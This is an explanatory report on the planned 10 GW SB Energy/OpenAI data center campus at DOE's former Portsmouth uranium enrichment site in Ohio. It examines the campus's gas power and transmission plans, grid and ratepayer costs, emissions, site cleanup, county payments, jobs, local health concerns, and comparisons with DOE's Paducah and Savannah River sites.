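The first part of the campus would run mostly on electricity from the existing grid. For the rest, SB Energy plans to build gas-fired power plants and pay AEP Ohio for new high-voltage lines. The plants would supply the regional grid run by PJM, and the campus would draw its electricity from that grid. Any shortage or surplus would affect other customers in the region, even though the Permitting Council promoted the campus as having "its own power supply".

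Some data centers run entirely on their own power. On 19 November 2026, the Ohio Power Siting Board approved gas plants in Fairfield and Pickaway counties that will each supply a neighboring data center without connecting to the grid, according to Pickerington Online's *OPSB Approves Natural Gas Power Plant in Millersport* (2026). The Fairfield project combines a 1,350 MW gas plant with 1,040 MW of batteries. SB Energy can instead use the grid as its backup, which is cheaper but means the campus shares a power supply with other customers.

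### From 800 MW to 10 GW

OpenAI expects the first 800 MW in 2028, "largely using existing AEP infrastructure". All capacity after that needs new power plants and lines. A co-chief executive of SB Energy said the company was working with AEP Ohio so that power would arrive just ahead of each new building, according to New Project Media's *Details emerge on CPV, SB Energy plants in Ohio*.

An SB Energy affiliate, Portsmouth Gas DevCo, plans to start building the first gas plant in early 2027 and to open it in phases from the third quarter of 2028, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. The plant would use both simple-cycle units, which burn gas to spin a turbine and release the hot exhaust, and combined-cycle units, which also use the exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. Combined-cycle units produce more electricity from the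 same gas but take longer to build.

That schedule is tight. SB Energy has allowed about 18 months before its first phase opens, while Competitive Power Ventures, another developer, has allowed three and a half years to build a 1,450 MW combined-cycle plant in Fayette County, Ohio. SB Energy might be able to meet its opening date by starting with the simple-cycle units.

PJM may not approve the grid connection before construction starts. If SB Energy met PJM's April 2026 deadline for requesting a connection, the studies would end between April 2027 and April 2028, and the company would have to start building without knowing the final terms.

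The same executive said SB Energy has also reserved delivery slots for turbines. New Project Media's report gives no manufacturer, number of turbines or delivery dates. A reserved slot holds a place in a manufacturer's queue, so it is weaker evidence than a firm order. DOE wrote in March that the project had secured equipment with long waiting times, but its only example was high-voltage electrical equipment.

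### The new lines and substations

AEP Ohio plans two 765-kilovolt lines to a new substation called Baku, near the campus. One would run from the Gavin Substation in Gallia County and the other from Hanging Rock, to the south. AEP Ohio is also studying a route through Pike, Ross and Pickaway counties. The campus needs several lines so it can keep running if one fails, according to AEP Ohio's *Piketon Area Improvements Project*.

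The strongest lines the old uranium plant relied on ran at 345 kilovolts. The power a line carries is proportional to its voltage multiplied by its current, so a 765-kilovolt line needs only 45% as much current to deliver the same power. The energy it loses as heat depends on the square of the current:

(345 ÷ 765)² ≈ 0.20

If the wires had the same resistance, the higher-voltage line would lose about a fifth as much energy. It can also carry far more power along a single route, which means fewer lines and less land.

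Even so, the lines would take up a lot of land. The Gavin line would be about 50 miles long, with steel towers at least 155 feet tall in a corridor 200 feet wide. That corridor would cover about 1,200 acres, more than six times the area DOE has leased for the campus.

The U.S. Department of Energy says the plan includes four new substations. A substation's transformers lower the voltage in steps until the data centers can use the power. Its circuit breakers disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second so that the fault does not shut down the other lines. The Ohio Farm Bureau expects extensive upgrades at substations along both routes as well.

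Both lines need the Siting Board's approval. AEP Ohio expects a decision on the Gavin line in early 2027 and hopes to have it working by late 2028, according to its June fact sheet, *Piketon Area Improvements Project* (2026). In March, AEP Ohio (2026) expected power to start flowing to the site in 2029. A delay to the new lines could hold up later buildings, but not necessarily the first 800 MW.

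### Would the gas plants be enough?

Gas would fuel at least 9.2 GW of the planned 10 GW of generation, and DOE has not said what would supply the rest. That 0.8 GW happens to equal the amount that the existing grid would supply first.

At full load, the campus would use 10 GW, more than the gas plants could supply even with every unit running.

The shortfall grows when a generating unit goes offline. The Fayette County plant would have two units of about 725 MW each. That is a reasonable guide to the size of a large modern unit, although SB Energy may choose different ones.

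| Situation | Gas power available | Shortfall at full load |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every unit running | 9.2 GW | 0.8 GW |
| One 725 MW unit stopped | about 8.5 GW | about 1.5 GW |
| A 1.77 GW plant stopped, for example by a pipeline failure | about 7.4 GW | about 2.6 GW |

SB Energy would need about 13 units of that size to reach 9.2 GW. If each were out of service for four weeks a year, an average of one would be out at any time. A fully loaded campus would often need about 1.5 GW from other PJM power plants. Building the missing 0.8 GW of generation would roughly halve that amount but still leave nothing in reserve.

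The campus will not always run at full load, because its cooling will need less power in cold weather and some computers will be idle or under repair. The gas plants could meet all the demand whenever cooling and other overhead added less than 15% to the computers' 8 GW. If the plants were available 90% of the time, they could produce an average of 8.3 GW over a year. If the campus used less than that on average, it could send more energy to the grid than it took.

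### Is there a surplus for consumers?

DOE says SB Energy has promised to make excess generation and transmission capacity available to the grid, increasing supply and lowering costs for consumers. The promise sets no minimum. In a notice to federal permitting officials, SB Energy described the gas plants' purpose as "to balance data center power demand". Co-chief executive Abhijeet Sathe said similarly in August, "We're going to generate an electron for an electron", according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PORTS Project Shows What Big Investment Should Bring* (2026). If SB Energy only matches the campus's demand, it will have no dependable surplus to sell.

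On hot afternoons, when PJM's customers need the most electricity, the campus would need more power for cooling, and gas turbines produce less because hot air is thinner. The campus could still have spare power on cool nights, but that would do little to prevent shortages.

The surplus could be larger for a while if the gas plants open before the data centers. The first plant could produce about 1 GW more than the first 800 MW of data centers would use. That would help the region until SB Energy opened more buildings. If the buildings opened first, PJM would have to supply them from a grid that is already short of capacity.

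DOE also says the campus will temporarily cut its electricity use or provide backup power during emergencies. This could help other customers more than occasional spare power, because shutting down the campus for a few hours while all its gas plants kept running could free as much as 9.2 GW. DOE does not say how much, how quickly or how often the campus would cut its use, and OpenAI did not repeat the promise when it joined the project.

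### What SB Energy has filed

SB Energy has sought detailed state approval for much less gas capacity than it has announced. Salley found a gas plant of up to 1.77 GW in Ohio EPA records from September and October. That is 19% of the announced 9.2 GW, or enough for about three of the campus's 17 buildings. Other published figures for what appears to be the same plant, the PORTS Energy Center, range from 1.7 GW to about 2 GW.

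The Siting Board has two cases, according to *Athens council to address Piketon data center* (Di Giovanni, 2026). Case 26-0746 covers a 1.83 GW plant, and case 26-1070 covers a second plant. The article puts their total at 10 GW, which would make the second plant about 8 GW. The second case is a sign that SB Energy is pursuing the full plan, but a company can open a case before it submits a full application. Competitive Power Ventures, for example, opened its case with a preliminary filing and planned to submit the full application later.

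The Board will hold a public hearing at 5 p.m. on 10 December 2026 in the Piketon High School auditorium, according to Buckeye Country 105.5, which linked to the Board's notice. The city of Athens, concerned about pollution downwind, planned to ask to become a formal party to the proceedings and had until 2 December to file. The Board can reject the power plants and lines, but it has no authority over the data centers.

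Running 9.2 GW of gas plants around the clock at about 52% efficiency would take roughly 1.4 billion cubic feet of gas a day, or about 1.5% of current US consumption. Salley found a proposal for a 33-mile gas pipeline in the same state records, and DOE mentioned a new interstate pipeline in March.

### Emissions

The first gas plant could emit more than 9 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026). The publication, run by an environmental group, compared that to the yearly emissions of 1.9 million cars and trucks. It said the plant could also emit nearly 2,400 tons a year of other harmful pollutants, including those that form smog and soot.

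These figures are probably close to an upper limit. A 1.77 GW plant running at full power all year would produce 15.5 terawatt-hours, so 9 million tons is about 0.58 tons per megawatt-hour. An efficient combined-cycle plant emits closer to 0.4 tons. The higher rate suggests either heavy use of simple-cycle units or a worst-case estimate, which is common in air permit applications.

If all 9.2 GW ran constantly at the first plant's rate, emissions would reach about 47 million tons a year. With efficient combined-cycle units throughout, they would be about 32 million. SB Energy's choice of equipment therefore makes a large difference, especially if it installs simple-cycle units to open sooner and then runs them all year. Smog, soot and similar pollution would total around 12,000 tons a year if it grew in proportion to capacity. These figures exclude gas that leaks from wells and pipelines.

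### What the project has promised to pay

DOE presents the Ohio project as an example of President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026, under which data center companies promise to cover the costs of their own power. DOE listed five ways the project would fulfil it:

- build, bring or buy new power
- pay for the lines and substations that deliver it
- pay for that capacity even when the campus does not use it
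- create local jobs
- support the grid in emergencies

The pledge is a political commitment, and DOE mentioned no penalty for breaking it. SB Energy's promises will bind the company only where it has put them into a contract, a rate approved by state regulators or the conditions of a permit, so a household whose bill rose could not claim a refund based on DOE's fact sheet.

The clearest promise is that SB Energy will pay the $4.2 billion cost of the transmission lines, as SB Energy, AEP Ohio and DOE all say. AEP's claims about the effect on bills vary. The company wrote in March that the payment would "help avoid increases" in transmission rates, but in its June fact sheet it promised "no impact on electricity bills for other Ohio residents". Its chief executive, Bill Fehrman, said AEP would build the lines "all without increasing customer rates", according to I-Connect007.

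In May, the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Who Pays for AEP's Piketon Power Line?* (2026) called for close scrutiny of AEP's claim. Lindsey Short, who directs the association's energy work, asked whether the customer would pay the full cost or whether some costs would "eventually find their way onto everyone else's bills". Sathe told the association's conference in August that SB Energy would pay for all the transmission. That addresses construction costs, but AEP did not explain in its fact sheet who would pay for maintenance or cost overruns.

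The risk to AEP's other customers also depends on when SB Energy pays. If it pays as AEP builds, they face little risk from the construction costs. If AEP borrows the money and collects it from SB Energy over decades, and SB Energy fails before paying it all, someone else could have to cover the balance. Megaproject, a trade publication, reported that SB Energy would cover the costs upfront, which is safer for other customers but would require SB Energy to raise most of the money first.

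DOE said in March that SB Energy and AEP "will agree to" a dedicated data center rate, so they apparently had not settled it yet. Under that rate, the project would pay for power plants and lines whether or not it used them. Ohio's utility regulator had already approved a special AEP rate for data centers in July 2025, according to a presentation by French, the regulator's chair. How well a dedicated rate would protect other customers depends mainly on how much of its reserved power the campus must pay for, how many years it must pay, and how much money it must put up in advance.

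### How costs could reach other customers

The promises mostly cover equipment built for the campus, so the campus could still push up prices in the markets that other customers use.

The largest risk comes from PJM's auctions for future capacity. Buyers across much of the region pay the same price, so one large new customer can raise costs for all of them. In a market of 150,000 megawatts, roughly PJM's size, an increase of $10 per megawatt per day would cost buyers about $550 million a year. SB Energy's payments for its own lines would not offset that increase.

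New gas plants would push capacity prices down, so it matters whether they open before the data centers. PJM's December 2025 auction fell 6.6 GW short, and adding 800 MW of demand without new supply would widen a gap of that size by 12%. SB Energy could prevent this by opening the first gas plant on time, but PJM would also have to accept that plant as reliable capacity.

In August, PJM asked federal regulators to approve a two-part plan that would cut power to data centers that do not bring their own supply (Douglas, 2026, *PJM Proposes Cutting Energy For Data Centers That Don't Bring Their Own*). Such a rule would give SB Energy a strong reason to finish its gas plants on time, and it would be easier to enforce than DOE's general promise about emergencies.

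Building too much can also be expensive. The Ohio River Valley Institute, a regional research group, cites analyses finding that PJM may have overstated growth in demand through 2029 by as much as half. Customers could then be locked into billions of dollars in unnecessary capacity costs, according to *The Risk of Overreaction to Grid Reliability Concerns in Pennsylvania* (O'Leary, 2026). The paper is about Pennsylvania, but Ohio is in the same market. The argument applies less directly to SB Energy's plants if Japan finances them as planned, because the investors would then bear much of the loss from weak demand.

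The campus could also affect other customers through gas prices, because its plants would compete for fuel with homes, factories and other power plants. Southern Ohio is close to some of the country's most productive gas fields, so drillers might meet much of the extra demand by producing more. But a steady new buyer of 1.4 billion cubic feet a day could raise regional prices, particularly in a cold winter when homes need gas for heating.

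The $4.2 billion may also leave out some grid work, because PJM's studies of the gas plants could identify upgrades on other parts of the grid. OpenAI says SB Energy will pay the full cost of upgrades needed to serve the data center, but there could still be a dispute over upgrades that also help other customers. AEP says the new lines will support future growth in the region, which could be a reason to ask others to share later costs.

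If OpenAI withdrew, the gas plants could sell their output to the rest of PJM, which would tend to lower electricity prices. But the power lines would be harder to reuse, because AEP Ohio is building them for a single customer that could use about as much power as all its existing customers combined. Megaproject puts the utility's current peak demand at 8 to 10.5 GW.

NVIDIA's guarantee reduces that risk indirectly. If OpenAI defaulted on one of the leases it covers, NVIDIA could take over the lease or help find another tenant, according to Data Center Frontier. A new tenant would use the lines and pay for electricity. But the guarantee protects the data centers' owners and gives AEP's other customers no right to payment.

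DOE goes further than AEP and says the project will lower prices. The project could do so if SB Energy opened the gas plants early, paid for all the grid work and cut the campus's demand during shortages. Buckeye Country 105.5 quoted economists Gabriel Lade and Jialiang Chen, who wrote in November that the campus would probably be consequential, "especially if we don't get the policy details right". The details that matter most to electricity customers are the dedicated rate, the terms of SB Energy's payments to AEP and PJM's rules for cutting power to data centers.

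## What does the project mean for the cleanup and the neighbours?

Cleanup crews will still be working on the Portsmouth Site when SB Energy is supposed to finish the campus. OpenAI expects the last buildings to be finished in 2032, while DOE expects to complete the cleanup between 2039 and 2043. SB Energy has promised to pay for faster cleanup, but DOE gave no amount or schedule when it announced the promise.

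### What the enrichment plant left behind

Decades of enrichment contaminated the plant's buildings, soil and groundwater with radioactive material and industrial chemicals. One of the most troublesome is trichloroethylene (TCE), a degreasing solvent that can cause cancer. It seeped into the ground and formed plumes, areas of polluted groundwater that can spread. DOE is monitoring and treating five of these plumes, according to *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

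DOE must also take down 415 buildings and other facilities, according to its *Portsmouth Strategic Vision*. The largest are the three enrichment buildings, each with more than 50 acres of floor. Another job is to convert leftover uranium hexafluoride, stored in steel cylinders, into a more stable form.

Before demolishing the first enrichment building, X-326, workers took more than a million contamination measurements and removed over 7,000 components, according to the Department of Energy's *Portsmouth D&D Program*. They put the rubble in an engineered landfill on the reservation. The Department of Energy (DOE) reported that the landfill needs more than twice as much soil as waste, and that much of this soil is dug out of old landfills and groundwater plumes. Reusing it saves DOE from buying clean soil and frees land for new uses, but the contamination stays in Pike County.

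Crews are now demolishing the second building, X-333. They spent just over a year removing nearly 15,000 asbestos panels from its walls, according to the Department of Energy's *Portsmouth Crews Remove 15,000 Panels From Facility, Advancing Demolition* (2026), and began cutting through the steel frame in the spring.

| Work | Status | Expected finish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demolish X-326 | Done | July 2024 |
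| Demolish X-333 | Under way | 2031, according to DOE; June 2033 in GAO's review |
| Demolish X-330 | Not started | 2034 |
| Decide on the final soil cleanup | Not made | After 2034 |
| Complete the whole cleanup | Under way | 2039 to 2043 |

DOE's record on cost is mixed. It finished work on X-326 15 months early and for $132 million, $28 million less than planned. But its estimate for all the demolition and decontamination at Portsmouth has risen by $2.7 billion since GAO's 2022 review, to $9.8 billion. DOE officials told GAO that they already knew about such increases and had been slow to update their database.

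### Is the leased land clean enough to build on?

DOE can release part of the reservation before it has cleaned up the rest. The requirements depend on whether it sells or leases the land. When it sells contaminated land, federal law generally requires it to guarantee in the deed that it has completed all necessary cleanup.

The Hall Amendment, which DOE used for the 189 acres at Portsmouth, sets a more flexible test for leases. DOE must determine that the land's condition and the lease terms are consistent with safety and with protecting health and the environment. It must also ask the state, or the federal Environmental Protection Agency at the most contaminated sites, to agree. DOE can therefore lease land that still has some contamination if the terms keep people away from the contamination, for example by restricting digging.

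The lease implies that DOE considered the 189 acres safe enough to lease, but it does not show that the land is ready for foundations. DOE reported no finding on its readiness in the March announcements or the two environmental forms, and it left the site assessment to the tenant. In August, OpenAI nevertheless described the land as remediated.

DOE does not expect to decide on the final soil cleanup until after 2034, when the campus should already be running. It can clear individual parcels sooner, but if it later wanted more soil removed, a data center built there would make digging difficult.

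### Who pays for a faster cleanup?

DOE announced in March that SB Energy had "committed to paying for accelerated cleanup and remediation". A SoftBank spokesperson repeated the promise in The Post's *Health concerns arise from upcoming Piketon gas plant, data center* and added that DOE was leading the work. Neither gave an amount, a start date or a list of the buildings and plumes the money would cover.

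The word "accelerated" suggests that SB Energy's money would come on top of federal money, but nothing DOE has announced would prevent Congress or DOE from cutting federal spending at Portsmouth by the same amount. Both would be strongly tempted to do so. In 2019, GAO found that the federal fund for cleaning up Portsmouth and its two sister plants was at least $25 billion short of the expected cost.

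DOE's published schedule so far shows no acceleration of its largest current job, the demolition of X-333. In an earlier plan, DOE expected to finish by 2031, and it still gave that date in June 2026, three months after announcing SB Energy's promise. The company may not have started paying yet.

SB Energy would gain most if the cleanup money went to clearing land it could build on, while neighbours might care more about the plumes closest to their wells.

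### What the county and its schools would receive

SB Energy promised $40 million for local communities in March, and OpenAI matched it in August. OpenAI says residents' priorities will shape how it spends its share, with schools, health care, housing and job training among the possible uses.

The county is negotiating for far more. The package would be worth about $3 billion to $4 billion if SB Energy builds all 17 data centers, according to Buckeye Country 105.5's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026). Most of that depends on how many buildings SB Energy completes, as the terms published by Pike County show:

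| Payment | Total | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early payments in place of property tax | $120 million | Due by September 2029, even if no building is operating |
| Annual payments in place of property tax | $1.38 billion | $5.4 million a year for each operating building, for 15 years |
| Upfront capital | $300 million | Due as SB Energy finances the first, third and fifth buildings, if it gets a sales tax exemption on construction materials |
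| Guaranteed local sales tax | $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion | Paid over 15 years for each operating building; conditions still under discussion |

Once the parties sign a binding agreement, only the first $120 million and a small fund for the county's expenses would be due even if nothing is built. If SB Energy built only the nine data centers that NVIDIA has agreed to guarantee, the annual payments in place of property tax would total about $730 million instead of $1.38 billion.

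In August, OpenAI predicted only "hundreds of millions of dollars" in state and local taxes over the project's lifetime. It did not publish its calculation, so the gap between its estimate and the county's is hard to explain. The county's total includes payments that replace taxes, and the two sides were still negotiating when OpenAI made its estimate.

The property tax SB Energy owes would depend partly on who owns the land. States and counties cannot tax federal property, and Forster reported that SB Energy would therefore be exempt on the DOE site. The exemption is clear for the land but less certain for the buildings, because a private company's building on federal land can be taxable. DOE's terms for Oak Ridge allowed for this. On the neighboring private land, SB Energy would normally owe tax on both land and buildings.

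Under the county's terms, whether a building is on private or DOE land would matter much less at first. Every building would get a full property tax exemption for 15 years, and SB Energy would make the same annual payment for each one. Schools could therefore receive money even for buildings on DOE land, which might otherwise have brought them none. After 15 years, buildings on private land would become taxable, while those on DOE land might not.

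In exchange, the county would give up ordinary property tax on the private land. SB Energy's total budget for data centers here and in Texas implies spending of roughly $9 billion on each Piketon building. The annual payment of $5.4 million is about 0.06% of that. Much of the $9 billion would buy equipment that may not count as real estate, but the full tax on a building would probably still be much larger than the payment.

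The Eastern and Scioto Valley school districts would share the payments with the county, two townships, a career center and a health board, in proportion to current tax rates. The Waverly and Western districts are outside that arrangement, but each would receive $5 million from every one of the three upfront payments, or $15 million if SB Energy makes all three.

### How many jobs?

Officials and companies have published very different estimates of construction jobs.

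| Source | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| U.S. Department of Energy, March | More than 10,000 over four years | More than 2,000 |
| OpenAI, August | 35,000 over six years | 2,500 |
| Federal projections reported by J News Network, October | Up to 30,000 at the peak | More than 1,000 |
| Pike County's terms and its lawyer, November | 25,000 to 30,000 | About 2,500 |

OpenAI's 35,000 could be compatible with a peak of 30,000 because the two figures measure different things. A peak is the largest number of people working at one time, but a total for the whole buildout can also include people who leave before others arrive.

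DOE's March figure of "more than 10,000" is harder to reconcile. It covers power plants, a gas pipeline and transmission lines as well as data centers, so it should be higher than an estimate for the data centers alone. DOE may have meant it as a cautious minimum. The permanent figures of "more than 1,000" and "more than 2,000" are also minimums, so they are compatible with 2,500. None of these sources published the method behind its number.

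DOE also expects tens of thousands of indirect jobs in manufacturing and services. Counting indirect jobs can make an industry look much larger. WOUB reported that Ohio's data centers directly employed 17,300 people in 2024, while a Chamber of Commerce report's total of about 90,000 included other kinds of jobs. Sean O'Leary of the left-leaning Ohio River Valley Institute told WOUB that eight gas-producing counties in the region remained among the country's poorest even though their economic output had soared.

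The 2,500 permanent jobs would pay an average of about $110,000, or $275 million a year in total. That is a lot of money in a county of about 27,000 people, although workers could commute from elsewhere. The construction workforce could be about as large as the county's whole population, which would strain housing and roads for years. John Oberle, the county's lawyer, told residents to expect "some disruption", according to Salley (2026), in *Do our lives not matter?*

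### Dust and health

Oberle was speaking at a public meeting on 24 November, where residents packed a county conference room. They talked about contaminated land, relatives who had died of cancer and letters from companies that wanted to buy their property.

The neighbours' fear of radioactive dust has some basis. Demolishing X-326 was dusty work, according to *Portsmouth's X-326 building demolition is dusty work* (2022), an article in the nuclear industry magazine Radwaste Solutions. Crews used a water cannon to spray the debris with fixative, a coating that holds dust down. They also sprayed the panels on X-333, the U.S. Department of Energy reported. SB Energy would dig up soil, which poses a different risk from tearing down an enrichment building. How serious that risk is depends on what the soil contains, which the site assessment should help determine.

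Vina Colley, a former electrician at the plant, told The Post that supervisors had ordered workers to pour contaminated waste down drains that led to a nearby creek. She developed tumours and other illnesses, and wants DOE to clean up the site and address the harm to victims before construction begins. The newspaper also cited a 2022 study by the epidemiologist Joseph Mangano, who found that Pike County had the highest cancer rate in Ohio. Mangano argued that the gap between Pike's rate and those of comparable counties was probably too large for poverty and other social factors to explain, and suggested the plant as a cause.

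The study is a good reason to investigate, but it compares counties, so it cannot show what caused any person's cancer or separate the plant's effects from those of smoking and other risks. It also cannot predict how much radioactive dust the new construction would raise. SoftBank's reply to The Post covered the cleanup but did not explain how SB Energy would control dust.

Independent air measurements would help settle the question. DOE has air monitors around the old plant, but some of them, along with six groundwater monitoring wells, are now on land the developer has bought. *‘Any pumping could pull the plumes off-site’* (Salley, 2026) reports that DOE told a sister company of the developer in a letter of 24 November that DOE needed permission to keep the monitors and wells there. Without permission, DOE would remove the equipment or abandon it in place, and neighbours could lose measurements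 just as construction began.

### Water

The campus should use far less water than the old plant, whose cooling towers continuously lost water through evaporation. OpenAI plans a closed-loop, air-cooled system, in which liquid carries heat away from the computers, fans cool the liquid, and it circulates again.

Once the system is full, OpenAI expects the data centers to use about as much water as an office building with a similar number of people. Offices typically use 15 gallons per worker per day, so 2,500 workers would use about 37,500 gallons a day. The enrichment plant's designers allowed for 40 million gallons a day, about a thousand times as much.

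OpenAI has not said how much water it needs to fill the system, but it has promised to publish the expected water use once the design is final. Its comparison also leaves out the gas plants, some of which would make steam and might need cooling water. Paul Mobley, a retired engineer, told The Post that the plants would draw water from the Scioto River, and he worried about contamination that had reached the river through local creeks.

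Even a small amount of pumping in the wrong place could spread the contaminated groundwater, because a well lowers the water level around it and draws groundwater in from all sides. In comments on SB Energy's permit application on 20 November, Ohio EPA warned that "any pumping of groundwater near the facility could pull the plumes off-site", Salley reported. That could include pumping to keep a foundation pit dry. The developers might not need to drill new wells if they use DOE's existing water system, but pumping during construction would still be a risk.

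### Air pollution and farmland

Most of the air pollution would come from the gas plants, whose emissions Ohio EPA must review before construction. Diesel backup generators, which many data centers run during power cuts and regular tests, could add to it. OpenAI has promised yearly reports on water, energy, local hiring and community spending, but not on air pollution.

The loss of farmland is more certain, even though SB Energy has reduced the area in its state application. Most of the parcels it first listed were farmland, and the company has since bought some of the land around the old plant. Forster noted that the former enrichment plant had an advantage over other rural sites because it had already been industrial for decades, but the fields next to it do not share that advantage.

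### Complaints about secrecy

The county and SB Energy began negotiating in July. In August, county commissioner Tony Montgomery praised the project in a statement published by SB Energy. The commissioners approved the outline terms on 18 November, about six days before the meeting where residents could comment on them. The negotiators had finished the document at 1:30 that morning, and the presiding commissioner said the board was seeing the full document for the first time, Salley reported.

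The commissioner presented this as evidence of openness, since the board had not kept a finished document from the public. Oberle told residents that "nothing has been decided" and cited 25 open houses and more than 28,000 postcards. The terms are not binding, so the county can still change them, but residents had little chance to influence the draft before their representatives voted for it.

Even reporters have had trouble following events. In November, the radio station Buckeye Country 105.5 could not confirm whether a state hearing on the project would take place that evening. It later concluded that officials had probably rescheduled the hearing.

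### The campaign for a statewide ban

Elsewhere in Ohio, a group called Conserve Ohio proposed amending the state constitution to ban new data centers with a peak load above 25 MW, according to the News and Sentinel's *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers* (2026). Each building planned at Piketon would have a peak load almost 19 times that limit.

The group needed about 413,000 valid signatures to put the question to voters on 3 November 2026. The Vindicator's *Voter issue on banning data centers in Ohio falls short of signatures* (2026) reported in June that it had fallen short. The group is now aiming for the 2027 ballot.

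Getting a ban on big data centers onto the Ohio ballot will be harder, according to Kasler (2026), in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*. The state requires signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and November's record turnout raised that number. But voters also opposed data centers in that election, so the campaign may find plenty of support. SB Energy plans to start its first buildings before the end of 2026, so a ban passed in 2027 would affect them only if it also covered projects already under construction.

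## How does Portsmouth compare with DOE's other sites?

Portsmouth appears to be the only DOE site with both a signed land lease and a customer for its data centers. DOE left it out of the first four sites it picked, in July 2025. DOE has since chosen developers for two of those four, Paducah and Savannah River, and turned down the proposals it received for Oak Ridge. It does not appear to have chosen a developer for Idaho.

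### How DOE cut 16 sites to four

On 24 July 2025, DOE chose four sites for AI data centers and energy infrastructure: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Its criteria were loose. The department's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025) calls the locations "well-situated for large-scale data centers, new power generation, and other necessary infrastructure". Energy Secretary Chris Wright added that the sites could make the grid more reliable, strengthen national security and reduce energy costs.

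DOE published no scores with its announcement and did not explain why it passed over the other 12 sites. It said "enormous interest" in its request for information (RFI) had helped it choose, but it kept the responses private.

All four sites have a history in nuclear weapons or nuclear research. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *Department Of Energy Solicits Proposals For AI Data Centers And Co-located Power* (2025), took this as a sign that DOE wanted to revive the nuclear industry. But Portsmouth has the same kind of history, so this does not explain why it is not among the four.

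The regional grids may better explain DOE's choice. None of the four sites is in PJM, the region with the worst results in the power forecast that DOE had published 17 days earlier. Portsmouth is in PJM, and so is Argonne, another candidate that DOE passed over. An official who believed the forecast had good reason to put large new data centers elsewhere. But DOE never gave this as its reason, and eight months later it announced a 10 GW campus inside PJM.

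DOE then invited proposals for each site separately. Perkins Coie listed the dates and the land on offer:

| Site | Invitation issued | Proposals due | Land on offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idaho | 9 September 2025 | 7 November 2025 | 44,000 acres |
| Oak Ridge | 30 September 2025 | 1 December 2025 | About 245 acres in two areas |
| Savannah River | 30 September 2025 | 6 December 2025 | 3,100 acres, of which DOE expected to lease 250 to 450 |
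| Paducah | 31 October 2025 | 30 January 2026 | About 785 acres |

Akers gave slightly different details for Paducah in her DOE presentation, with a release date of 4 November and up to 700 acres.

At every site, companies could propose a data center with its own power supply, a plan to build the two in phases, or only the energy project. DOE preferred newer technologies such as advanced nuclear reactors and geothermal plants, which use heat from underground.

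In July 2025, DOE suggested that it could select partners by the end of the year. DOE's deadline for proposals at Paducah made that impossible there, and it did not select partners at Savannah River until July 2026.

### Paducah, the sister plant

Paducah is the DOE site most like Portsmouth. Both plants enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, and both have large contaminated buildings, polluted groundwater and power connections far bigger than an ordinary factory needs.

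DOE's 2025 RFI listed more power at Paducah than at Portsmouth (3 GW compared with 2.2 GW) but less water (30 million gallons a day compared with 40 million). Paducah had also kept enriching uranium until 2013, 12 years longer than Portsmouth, so its equipment had spent less time out of use. Perkins Coie found Paducah particularly appealing because it could connect to MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States. Any of these advantages could have led DOE to prefer Paducah, but DOE did not compare the two plants publicly.

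DOE announced its choice of developers on 29 July 2026. Brookfield, an investment firm, would develop and operate a 1.8 GW data center campus. NextEra Energy, a power company, would build 2 GW of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries at or near the site. The project would cost more than $100 billion and finish in 2031, according to DOE's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). DOE named no tenant. Kentucky's utility regulator still had to approve the agreement to supply the campus with power.

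DOE described its Paducah, Kentucky, project as building on the "partnership model" it had announced at Portsmouth four months earlier. Andy Barr, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, said he had personally pressed Wright to help make the Paducah project happen.

Portsmouth is still ahead in most respects. SB Energy reportedly signed its lease there in February 2026, and OpenAI agreed in August to rent the whole campus. That month, DOE was still working to complete and sign leases at both Portsmouth and Paducah, according to Hellbender Press' *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (2026). Since SB Energy already had 189 acres at Portsmouth, DOE may have been preparing to lease the company more land.

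Paducah could still finish first because it is much smaller. DOE gave 2031 as its completion date, while OpenAI expects the Portsmouth campus to be complete in 2032. OpenAI expects 800 MW at Portsmouth in 2028, but DOE did not say when the first Paducah building would open, so the early stages of the two projects can't be compared.

DOE expects Paducah to cost more than $100 billion for 1.8 GW, or at least $56 billion per gigawatt. SoftBank's Masayoshi Son put Portsmouth at $500 billion, a much larger total, but his figure works out to $50 billion per gigawatt, which is in line with DOE's for Paducah.

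DOE's job estimates for the two sites are less consistent. It expects about 8,000 construction jobs at Paducah. At the same rate per gigawatt, Portsmouth would have about 44,000, but DOE's estimate in March was "more than 10,000". Construction jobs should not rise in exact proportion to capacity, because crews can move from one building to the next, but the gap is another sign that DOE's figure for Portsmouth was a cautious minimum. Paducah's 600 permanent jobs would scale to about 3,300 at Portsmouth, somewhat more than the 2,500 OpenAI expects there.

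DOE expects cleanup to take much longer at Paducah, Kentucky, than at Portsmouth, where it expects to finish between 2039 and 2043. It has projected that the Paducah cleanup will finish in 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). The Paducah campus is due to open in full more than 30 years before that cleanup ends. SB Energy promised to pay for faster cleanup at Portsmouth, but DOE mentioned no such payment from Brookfield or NextEra when it announced the Paducah project.

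### Savannah River

The Savannah River Site made plutonium and tritium for nuclear weapons. It covers 310 square miles and still handles nuclear material, so a developer would have to fit its work around continuing federal operations. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, ran the competition.

On 20 July 2026, the NNSA chose Amentum, an American engineering company, to negotiate a lease in phases at Savannah River. Amentum would build a 1 GW data center there with about 2 GW of generation, using natural gas at first and nuclear power later. DC BLOX, which builds data centers and fiber-optic networks, would be a partner, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).

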